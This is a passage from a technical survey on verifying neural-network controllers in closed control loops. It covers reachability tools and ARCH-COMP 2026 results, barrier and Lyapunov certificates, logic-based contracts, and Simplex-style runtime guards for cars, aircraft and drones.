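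Both sets are hard to compute because many inputs to a network can give the same output, so the network can't be run in reverse. FABRIC starts with a box of candidate states and finds the smallest and largest value of each variable from which the next state could fall in the target. These values form a smaller box, on which the approximations of the plant and the network are tighter, so it repeats the search there. For the states that must reach a goal, its best method samples points from this box, keeps those whose successors all lie in the target, and fits a new box among them. It accepts the new box only if a forward analysis confirms that all successors of the states in it lie in the target.

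If the forward set after 47 steps lies inside the backward set of states that must reach the goal within three more, the proof for all 50 steps is complete. On a model of a simple car with a controller of about a thousand neurons, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids danger. On an easier problem, the backward analysis took more time than it saved, and on a rotating body with six state variables, the two FABRIC runs together took up to twice as long as one forward run. Working backwards seems to save time only when the last few forward steps are the slow ones.

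### Branch and bound for the whole loop

Verifiers for networks alone became so strong by combining branch and bound with fast linear bounds. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, which applies the same combination to the loop. The obstacle was that a bound propagator has rules for a fixed list of simple operations, such as ReLU, but none for a term in the plant's dynamics like speed times the cosine of the heading.

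CLIPPER evaluates each such term on a grid and bounds it above and below with surfaces made of flat pieces. It then replaces each surface with a single flat one and tunes its slopes by gradient steps, much as α,β-CROWN tunes its lines for a ReLU. CLIPPER can then treat the plant as another layer of the network and pass bounds through the whole unrolled loop.

When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into smaller pieces. It can fix a neuron as on or off, as network verifiers do, or cut the range of a state variable at any time step. It estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and uses the best one. In two tests with the same number of pieces, cutting in the middle of the run as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only at the start.

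Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, after converting the plants from continuous to discrete time. They credit CLIPPER with solving 10 instances and CORA with solving 8. (This CORA is a tool from the Technical University of Munich, not the VNN-COMP benchmark of the same name.) Four of the 12 properties are false, and for those a tool only had to compute the reachable sets to count as solving the instance. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five, with the rotating body accounting for the difference.

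CLIPPER's gain over older tools of its own kind is much larger. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify translate the loop into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and solve it exactly. On a problem where a spinning weight has to steady a cart, they took 562 and 984 seconds respectively, while CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds. They accept only networks with ReLU-type activations and could handle only four of the 12 instances.

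CLIPPER stores its results as boxes, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. CORA was faster on the simple car and on both versions of a navigation task, where the heading turns. It also produced the smallest final sets on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the ARCH-COMP runs, and most of the error came from the plant. In a first pass over the simple car's network, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either on or off. On problems of this size, a better method for analyzing the network would hardly change the outcome. This makes it less likely that progress on verifying networks alone will carry over to closed loops, though the network could matter more with larger controllers.

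### ARCH-COMP 2026

The 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP was the eighth to cover loops with neural controllers. Four tools took part, using the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers call it a friendly competition and publish no ranking. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines bounds from α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax, from Georgia Tech, is built for speed on graphics processors. It treats the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems.

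| Problem | State variables | Network runs | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 2 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
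| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |

*Selected results from Sasaki and colleagues.*

On the other five benchmarks, these three tools agreed wherever they tried the same instance, and none needed more than 66 seconds. Overall, the verdicts hardly changed from 2025. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its double pendulum time from 40 minutes to 14.

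The airplane shows how useful a counterexample about a loop can be. JuliaReach found that if each uncertain quantity starts at its highest value, the airplane leaves its permitted range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach found failing runs too. CORA and JuliaReach compute a guaranteed enclosure around the failing run rather than rely on an ordinary simulation, because simulating continuous motion introduces small errors.

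In the quadrotor problem, a network with three layers of 64 neurons has to bring a small aircraft to an altitude of about 1 m within 5 s. The aircraft's position and speed in each of three directions may start up to 0.4 away from zero. CROWN-Reach proved this in almost an hour by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only after each of the six starting ranges was shrunk to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. A result given only as "proved" or "unknown" doesn't show how long the tool took or how much of the starting set it covered.

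The **docking** problem has only four state variables and a plant with linear equations, yet nobody has solved it. The spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's curved shape, which no other benchmark has. The small starting margin may also be a reason. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, a margin of less than 2%. Any over-approximation larger than that makes the proof fail, even if every real trajectory is safe. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of starting speeds, which raises the margin in that corner to about half the limit. CORA had a different problem, as its computed set grew explosively over time while its simulations looked stable.

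The cart-pole problem is hard because a proof must cover 500 runs of the network. A cart has to balance a pole by moving back and forth, and the network gives it a new command every 0.02 s over the 10 s that the property covers. From the eighth second on, the cart's position and the pole's angle must stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA's proof covers 40% of each starting range, which is under 3% of the volume of starting states.

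The two navigation networks are the same size, both steer a robot around an obstacle, and differ only in their training. The designers trained one in the usual way and the other on whole sets of states at a time, so that small differences in the state change its output less. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Shen and Chou go further and make the size of the computed reachable set part of what training minimises. Their networks performed only slightly worse than ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. This may be the easiest remedy for anyone who can still choose how to train the controller.

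### How far loops lag behind networks

The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The docking controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, has about 68,000 parameters. VGG-16, the image classifier that α,β-CROWN verified completely, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the docking controller and more than 10,000 times as many inputs as any of these controllers.

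That comparison overstates the advantage of verifiers for networks alone. Each VGG-16 property covers one run on slightly changed versions of one picture, whereas the quadrotor proof covers 50 successive runs from every starting point in a region almost a metre across. The small input sets used for VGG-16 leave few neurons undecided. A closed loop's starting set is larger, and the verifier can't limit how large the later sets become.

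Sasaki and colleagues explain the gap similarly. They attribute it to the repeated interaction between the network and the state, and to frequent control steps, each of which adds some over-approximation. They also say that scale is still a problem for both the controller and the plant. CLIPPER's preference for splitting states and the cart-pole result both fit this explanation.

The thousand-neuron limit is a limit of the benchmarks, though, not a measured limit of the tools. CROWN-Reach's developers say that its bounds for the controller scale to very large networks, and the organisers want bigger networks and richer plants in future editions. Many control tasks also don't need a large network. A few hundred neurons are often enough when the inputs are a dozen physical quantities. Size becomes a serious obstacle when the controller works from camera images.

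Part of the gap may also exist because fewer teams work on closed loops. Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 contest for networks alone, compared with four in the closed-loop contest. Sasaki and colleagues still describe the properties to be verified in a plain text file and share the plants as program code, which each team adapts to its own tool. They suggest that a common format like VNN-LIB would make it easier for new teams to join.

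A bigger computer would not remove the time limit. The longest period that any tool covered from a full starting set was 20 s, and aircraft fly for hours. A short proof can sometimes cover all time. If the computed set at the end of the period lies inside the starting set, and the plant's equations don't change, the same proof applies again from there, and so on forever. In the one-variable example this happens after one step, because the range from −0.5 to 0.5 lies inside the range from −1 to 1. The cart-pole property nearly meets this condition. It requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and turning speed to end well inside their starting ranges, but it doesn't limit the cart's speed.

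## The case for joining the two levels with contracts and invariants

A proof about one control step covers all time if that step always leads back into the set of states it started from. The verifier then doesn't need to compute a long chain of reachable sets, and can often reduce the question about that one step to one about the network alone. People who favor this approach derive the network's specification from the system requirement and the plant's equations. If that works, they have an answer to the complaint that useful input-output specifications are scarce.

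### One step instead of many

Take the one-variable loop again, now with a network as the controller:

x(k+1) = x(k) + N(x(k)).

The state has to stay between −1 and 1. Suppose a verifier proves one input-output property:

for all x in [−1, 1], N(x) is within 0.1 of −0.5x.

The next state is then within 0.1 of 0.5x, so its absolute value is at most 0.6, and a single query is enough to prove that [−1, 1] is an invariant. Error doesn't build up, because the proof never passes a computed set from one step to the next.

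This property is stricter than the requirement. The next state stays in [−1, 1] as long as N(x) lies between −1 − x and 1 − x. At x = 1, that allows any output from −2 to 0, while the first property allows only −0.6 to −0.4. But the stricter property leaves room for outside disturbances of up to 0.4 per step.

Both versions require the network to meet a condition at every state in the interval, including states that the loop never visits. If the loop always starts near 0, a network that violates the condition only at x = 0.9 may still be safe. Forward reachability could prove that, but the one-step check would fail.

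### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Most invariants are not intervals, so engineers describe them with a function. A barrier function B gives every state a number, and the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form the proposed invariant. With I for the starting states and A for the unsafe ones, it has to satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I,

B(x) > 0 for every x in A,

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, N(x))) ≤ 0.

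For the interval, B(x) = |x| − 1. Each condition covers at most one step, but together they rule out an unsafe state at any later time.

A plant that moves continuously needs a condition on the rate of change. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give one that amounts to

dB/dt ≤ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, for some α > 0.

B may rise while the state is well inside the set, but the permitted rate of increase drops to zero at the edge. For the braking car, B = v²/16 − d, which stays constant under full braking.

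A Lyapunov function V shows that the loop settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and

V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

V then shrinks by at least a fraction κ at every step. If this holds wherever V is below some level ρ, those states also form an invariant.

In the one-variable loop, V(x) = |x| is a natural choice. With the tolerance of 0.1, its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| only when |x| exceeds 0.2. The property therefore shows that the state ends up within about 0.2 of zero, but not that it settles at zero.

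### Asking a network verifier about a loop

The inequalities involve the plant and the certificate (the function B or V) as well as the network. α,β-CROWN can bound any function built from a list of simple operations that includes sines, products and divisions. Engineers can therefore write the network, the plant and the certificate as one function and use the verifier to check that function's sign.

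One obstacle is that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, while most invariants are curved. Requiring V to fall everywhere in a surrounding box D would be too strict, and the proof would often fail even for a valid certificate. Li and colleagues instead move the restriction into the property. For every x in D, the verifier has to prove that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x, N(x)) is in D.

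States outside the proposed invariant satisfy the first alternative automatically.

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks include questions of this kind. LSNC-ReLU is about a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and most of its properties require a Lyapunov function V to decrease within a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties in 2026 and falsified the other 12. No other tool proved any of the properties.

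The second benchmark, cersyve, comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each certificate is itself a network. The verifier has to show that the certificate's set contains no unsafe state and that the loop cannot leave the set. Each task comes with one certificate from a first round of training and one that the designers fine-tuned. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, six true and six false.

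The contest for networks alone already includes proofs about closed loops over unlimited time, which the contest for closed loops does not. The designers supplied the certificates along with the plant, so the verifiers did not have to find them.

### Deriving the network's condition by logic

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, keeps the plant and the network separate, whereas LSNC-ReLU and cersyve merge the plant into the network. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ holds after every run of the program α. A person proves such formulas with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each step.

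*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car is at position p, and the controller sets its velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The position p must stay positive.

1. The engineer writes a control envelope, a rule that says which commands are allowed without choosing among them. Here any v with p + Tv > 0 is allowed.
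2. The engineer proves that every controller within the envelope keeps p positive forever. Until the next command, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv, and both are positive.
3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command.
4. A network verifier checks that the network obeys this formula throughout the invariant: for all p > 0, p + T·N(p) > 0.

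If the last check succeeds, the loop containing the network is safe for any number of iterations. The theorem prover works without the network's weights, and the network verifier doesn't have to handle differential equations. Retraining the network requires repeating only the fourth step.

For cruise control, the result looks familiar. Let d be the gap to the car ahead, v the speed at which it closes, and b the strongest braking. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b) with d positive, so the gap is at least the stopping distance. The network may leave v unchanged only if d − Tv > v²/(2b). With b = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this becomes d > v²/16 + 0.1v, so the network has to act in exactly the situations where the earlier braking rule applied. If the network lets the closing speed grow at a rate a, the condition is

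d − Tv − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2b),

which means that the gap will still exceed the stopping distance at the next command. A further clause rules out a collision between two commands.

These conditions contain squares, and in 2024 the standard network verifiers accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, N3V, that encloses each curved condition between straight lines and divides the problem into queries those verifiers accept. When a query yields a counterexample, N3V tests it against the exact condition. This test takes little computation because a ReLU network is a single linear formula in the region around the counterexample. For one aircraft network, a naive division could have produced 39 trillion queries, but N3V needed about 19,000. Support for nonlinear conditions has since improved. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows them, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of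 a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in 2026.

### What the case studies found

| Controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 256 neurons | unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs | 87–300 s |
| The same network after retraining | proved, except for some gaps below 0.08 | 70–277 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | proved | 17 and 21 min |
| Aircraft, after each of six stronger advisories | falsified | 3.7–5.5 h |
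| Airship in gusty wind | potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space | 4.1 h |

*Results of N3V, from Teuber and colleagues. Cruise-control times vary with how finely N3V approximated the curves.*

The aircraft networks have 270 neurons each and output advisories for a pilot to climb or descend. Their envelope and invariant came from an earlier proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, including Platzer. In one counterexample, the network's advisory changes from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two successful proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they exclude cases where the network outputs "clear of conflict". In a partial search without the level-flight assumption, Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for those two networks.

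The airship example is the best argument for joining the two levels with contracts and invariants. Its controller flew 30,000 steps in simulation without a crash, and its designers expected the proof to succeed. The controller's unsafe commands matter only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws the wind at random.

Teuber and colleagues also ran four closed-loop tools on the larger network design from the retrained cruise-control problem. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s from 0.009% of the states. N3V proved safety from all the states for unlimited time in 124 s. The comparison favors N3V, which started from an invariant that people had already worked out, while the other tools had none. The tools also date from 2022, and the test allowed braking of 100, which in m/s² is far beyond any road car. Even so,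 better bounds alone seem unlikely to extend a proof from 0.1 s to unlimited time.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. The envelope may forbid harmless commands, so a network can violate the derived condition without ever causing a crash. For the cruise control and the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues traced counterexamples to actual collisions or near-collisions, which showed that those violations were dangerous.

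### Contracts between several components

A car has sensors, brakes and ordinary software as well as a network. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract, and the system proof uses only the contracts. Corina Păsăreanu, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu proposed this in 2018 for autonomous systems with neural components. A classifier's contract needs to cover only the situations in which its mistakes can change the outcome, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty.

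The braking car needs three contracts once its distance sensor is imperfect:

- **Sensor:** assuming normal weather, the reading is within 1 m of the true distance.
- **Network:** assuming such readings, it commands full braking whenever the reading is at most v²/16 + 0.1v + 1.
- **Brakes:** assuming a command for full braking, they slow the car by at least 8 m/s².

The extra metre in the network's rule compensates for the sensor's error. Each component guarantees what the next one assumes, and together these guarantees keep the car within the invariant d > v²/16.

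The invariant keeps the argument from being circular, even though each reading depends on the car's position, which depends on the network's earlier commands, which depended on earlier readings. If the car is in the invariant at one reading, the contracts guarantee that it stays there until the next one, and the same argument applies from that reading. A supplier can replace the network without changing the rest of the proof if the new network meets the same contract.

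In practice the two halves of such a proof are written in different tools, and somebody has to copy the network's property from one to the other without a mistake. The Vehicle language, by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, removes this step. An engineer states the property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for a network verifier and into a statement for Agda, a proof assistant, where the engineer can use it in a proof about the whole system. Its developers used it to prove that, in a simple model, a car steered by a network stays on the road in a crosswind. Teuber and colleagues object that Vehicle can import only linear properties in a fixed form, which would exclude the cruise-control condition above.

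### Finding the invariant

The set of states that are currently safe is rarely an invariant. A car 1 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Somebody has to find a smaller set that excludes such states, and no general method does this reliably. For cars and aircraft, control theorists have often found such sets already, and the logical approach depends on their results.

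The alternative is to train a network as the certificate. A verifier searches for states that break the conditions, the designers add them to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses this cycle to learn reachable sets and describes the verification as computationally intensive.

Yang and colleagues identify three reasons this gets harder as state variables are added. Counterexamples become extremely sparse, yet a single one invalidates the certificate. Verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and checking a fairly small certificate for a four-variable system took them more than two hours. The set also tends to shrink during training, and in some of their experiments it became empty. An empty set contains no unsafe states and nothing can leave it, so a verifier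 that checks only those two conditions will accept it.

To address the first problem, they search for counterexamples in large batches by gradient steps and call the exact solver only when that search finds none. To stop the shrinking, they penalise certificates that exclude a safe state from which the loop enters the set in one step. They also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces, which speeds up the solver. With these techniques they obtained verified certificates for all nine cersyve tasks, whereas most earlier methods handled fewer than four state variables. Reachability tools can still handle more state variables, since two of them proved the quadrotor property with 12.

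If the search fails, nobody learns much. The loop may be unsafe, or it may have an invariant that the training didn't find.

### When an assumption fails

When the network's condition is derived from a model of the plant, an error in the model carries over into the condition. LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor, so its proofs apply to that approximation. Prebet and colleagues remove part of this dependence in their proof for highway driving by leaving braking power and reaction time as symbols, which may vary within bounds during the trip. A car with different brakes then needs new numbers and a new check of the network, but no new system proof. However, their model has a single lane, so it does not cover a car that cuts in from the next lane.

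A broken assumption can make the braking car crash. At 20 m/s, the network has to brake once the reading is 28 m or less. Suppose fog makes the sensor read 3 m too far. When the true distance is just above 25 m, the reading is just above 28 m, so the network doesn't have to brake yet. By the next reading, the car is about 23 m away but needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. This can happen even though the network and the brakes both satisfy their contracts and every proof is correct.

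Prebet and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch, between the simulator used to train their highway networks and the written specification behind the proof. After trying to repair the inconsistencies, they still found numerous counterexamples, which they take as a sign of faults in the training environment. The failed check exposed this problem before anyone drove the car. A sensor that breaks its contract on the road will go undetected unless something checks the assumption while the car is moving.

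## The case for verifying a guard around an unverified network

A check that runs while the car is moving can override the network as well as reveal a broken assumption. People who favor this approach argue that nobody needs to prove anything about the network if a simple, verified component can always override it in time.

For example, suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. A short checker can test whether its output is in order and contains the original items. If the output fails, a slow but verified program sorts the list again, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program did. Permission rules for software agents use the same idea. A car is harder to guard than a sorting program because nobody can undo a crash, so the guard has to act while the car can still stop.

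### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described such an arrangement for control systems. Crenshaw (2008) describes this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply this architecture to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. The network normally runs the machine as the high-performance controller. A much simpler safe controller can stop the machine or keep it stable. A safety monitor switches between the two controllers based on the machine's state. The researchers built one version for a rotating arm that has to balance a pendulum upright, and another for a small rover.

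In their design, the network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the safe controller run in an isolated part of the same chip. The monitor can therefore also take over when the network's output arrives late, and an attacker who breaks into the Linux side cannot reach the monitor. A proof about the function N does not cover late outputs or attacks of this kind.

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch to the safe controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit at that moment, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. The recoverable states form an invariant set under the safe controller. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, the machine could leave this set between checks. A common rule is to shrink the set by the furthest the state could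 move before the next check, and to switch at the first check that finds the machine outside the smaller set.

### The switching distance for the braking car

For the braking car, the safe controller is full braking and the recoverable states are those with d > v²/16. At 20 m/s, the car can recover only if the obstacle is more than 25 m away. The guard checks every 0.1 s, and the engine can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s².

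In the worst case, the guard leaves the network in control and the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. By then the car has travelled

20 · 0.1 + ½ · 3 · 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m

and its speed is 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/16 ≈ 25.8 m. The guard therefore has to take over unless the obstacle is more than about 27.8 m away. Delays and weak brakes increase this distance considerably:

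| Case, at 20 m/s | Guard takes over at |
|---|---|
| Check every 0.1 s, braking at 8 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | 33.4 m |
| Wet road, braking at 5 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Check every 1 s | 54.6 m |

*Each row after the first changes one assumption.*

Teuber and colleagues' condition for cruise control gives the same 27.8 m with the numbers in the first row. They had to prove that the network meets the condition in every state of the invariant, whereas a guard only has to check it for the current state, ten times a second.

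### A proof that covers every network

Let G(x, u) be the guard's output when the state is x and the network commands u. It equals u if the obstacle is beyond the switching distance for the current speed, and full braking otherwise. The loop becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), G(x(k), N(x(k)))).

With S for the set of recoverable states, it is enough to prove that

for every x in S and every command u, f(x, G(x, u)) is in S.

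This is the one-step condition for an invariant, with "every command" in place of the network's command. The result is a system property because it concerns the car's states over unlimited time, but the proof does not depend on N. The only limit on u is what the engine and brakes can physically do.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, conclude that such a guard keeps the whole system safe "regardless of the chosen primary controller", which here is the neural network. They add that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes.

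However, the proof can't rely on anything the network does well, so it doesn't show that the car ever arrives. It would hold even for a network that always accelerates toward the nearest obstacle, although the guard would keep triggering emergency braking throughout the trip. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the controller.

### Shields and reachability filters

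A guard can intervene less often if it checks the network's command as well as the car's state. At 20 m/s with 27.5 m left, the rule above applies the brakes whatever the network commands. But if the network only commands the car to hold its speed, the car needs just 27 m to stop, so the guard doesn't need to overrule the command.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call this kind of guard a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A shield placed before the network gives it a set of safe actions to choose from, which in this case would be any acceleration up to about 1.9 m/s². A shield placed after the network replaces the network's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the network can train without having to crash.

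A shield needs a model of the agent's surroundings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically for small grid worlds, where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. The tool computes the shield once, before training, and assumes that the pursuer makes the worst possible moves. Generating the model is convenient here because a grid world is already a program, but nobody can generate a model of a road in the same way.

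For machines that move continuously, engineers can compute the recoverable states by reachability analysis. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines a value function

V(x) = max over controls of ( min over time of ℓ(x(t)) ),

where ℓ is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. V(x) is thus the smallest margin that the best possible control can guarantee from x. For the braking car, ℓ is the gap d and the best control is full braking, so V = d − v²/16. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) gives the matching filter, which passes on any controller's command while V is positive and switches to the best control when V reaches zero. A filter that checks only at intervals needs an extra margin, like the 2.8 m at 20 m/s.

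Computing V takes a lot of computation for machines with many state variables. It takes less to choose one backup maneuver in advance and simulate it from the current state. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the current state is recoverable. This method can miss states where only a different maneuver would work, so the guard may act earlier than it has to.

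### Guards that have flown

The guard with the best record is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which overrides a human pilot rather than a neural network. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Avoiding the ground suits a guard unusually well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always a good fallback.

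Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on a more general guard, which they tested on a modified F-16 over five flights in September 2024. Its backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup,

where λ rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The test team told the pilot to try to break the limits. In all 14 tests the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It did exceed its limits on g-forces, by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the guard's model of them. The guard also stepped in well before the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup.

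No network flew the aircraft in those tests. In principle the result also applies to a network, because the proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from. However, a network might give sequences of commands that no pilot would try. Tests with software in control have begun. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes 2026 work on the same aircraft that included an outside company's autonomous agent and new rules to keep autonomous vehicles within set limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) puts guards around networks trained to steer satellites.

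The evidence from autonomous driving is weaker. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of networks that drive from raw sensor data, finds mostly benchmark scores rather than safety certificates. It predicts that practical systems will need guards of some kind.

### Guards in aviation standards

Aviation has a published standard for guards, but its standard for learned components is still unfinished. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying a component before it flies. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind. The unverified part can be a network, commercial software or a human. One of the standard's examples is a system that keeps a piloted aircraft from hitting the ground, where the pilot is the unverified part.

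F3269 adds a fourth part to the Simplex design, an input manager that checks the data the guard relies on. It also separates the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, where the guard takes over. For the car at 20 m/s, the bound would be a gap of 0 m and the threshold a gap of 27.8 m. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They may use the guard only where its monitor can detect the danger and its fallback can handle it.

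The standard also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms and warns against using a guard to make up for a badly designed network. It allows designers to upgrade the network after certification, which would be much harder if the certificate depended on a proof about the network. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a different kind of guard in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The full table of collision-avoidance advisories is too large for current aircraft computers, so engineers compress it into a network, which gets some entries wrong. The researchers compare the network with the full table at every point of a grid and store the exceptions in a small table that overrides the network. Their best networks get at least 97% of entries right, and the combined system matches the full table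 at every grid point.

This guard is specific to one network, so retraining means rebuilding the table of exceptions. The comparison also leaves out inputs between grid points. It establishes only an input-output property, that the advisories match the table. Whether those advisories keep aircraft apart depends on the table and on what the pilots do.

### What a guard costs

A guard's proof is only as reliable as its model of the plant. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², a car that starts to brake 27.8 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s hits it at about 11 m/s. Designers can assume wet roads throughout, but then the guard brakes about 15 m too early on a dry road and may overrule a network that was about to brake at the right moment. Nesti and colleagues used limits on speed and distance for their rover instead, because equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write.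 The guard also needs correct readings of d and v, so fog could make it fail, just as it made the contracts fail.

The fallback has to be safe too. Full braking is safe in the example because nothing is behind the car. On a busy motorway it may cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows that a more cautious guard can keep a car from finishing its route in time. In this driving simulator study, a check rejects plans that look too risky and starts a recovery. On 34 routes, a stricter setting than the designers' choice cut collisions from two to one but raised the number of routes that ran out of time from two to eight. The increase in timeouts is more convincing than the drop in collisions, because a difference of one collision means little in so small a test, especially since a setting between those two produced five.

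Better information can make a guard less disruptive. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), also a simulation study, the driving network shares its lane data with the guard. The guard can then identify some reported obstacles as outside the car's lane, and it often just releases the throttle when it would otherwise brake hard.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested the approach on a harder case. They simulated delivery drones whose network adjusts their speed to keep them 100 m apart while satellite positioning is unreliable. A guard that overrode unsafe commands made no measurable difference. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every command when positioning was only slightly degraded. At another setting, the drones did worse than with no guard. Near-collisions fell by 90% when the network stayed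 in control but its input was the most dangerous traffic consistent with the readings. With perfect positioning, however, this method raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run.

Zongo and Wei still see a reason to override commands, since only that method can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network. But such a guarantee can leave out a lot. Their own guard predicts one second ahead on the assumption that the other drone keeps its speed for that second, although every drone in the simulation can change speed.

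## Does a correct network make a safe system?

The fast braking car obeyed its rule and still hit the obstacle, but that example was designed to fail. If trained networks can fail in the same way, a proof about the network alone is weak evidence that the system is safe. ACAS Xu is the best test of this because researchers have analyzed its networks both on their own and as part of a control loop.

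### Ten properties of 45 networks

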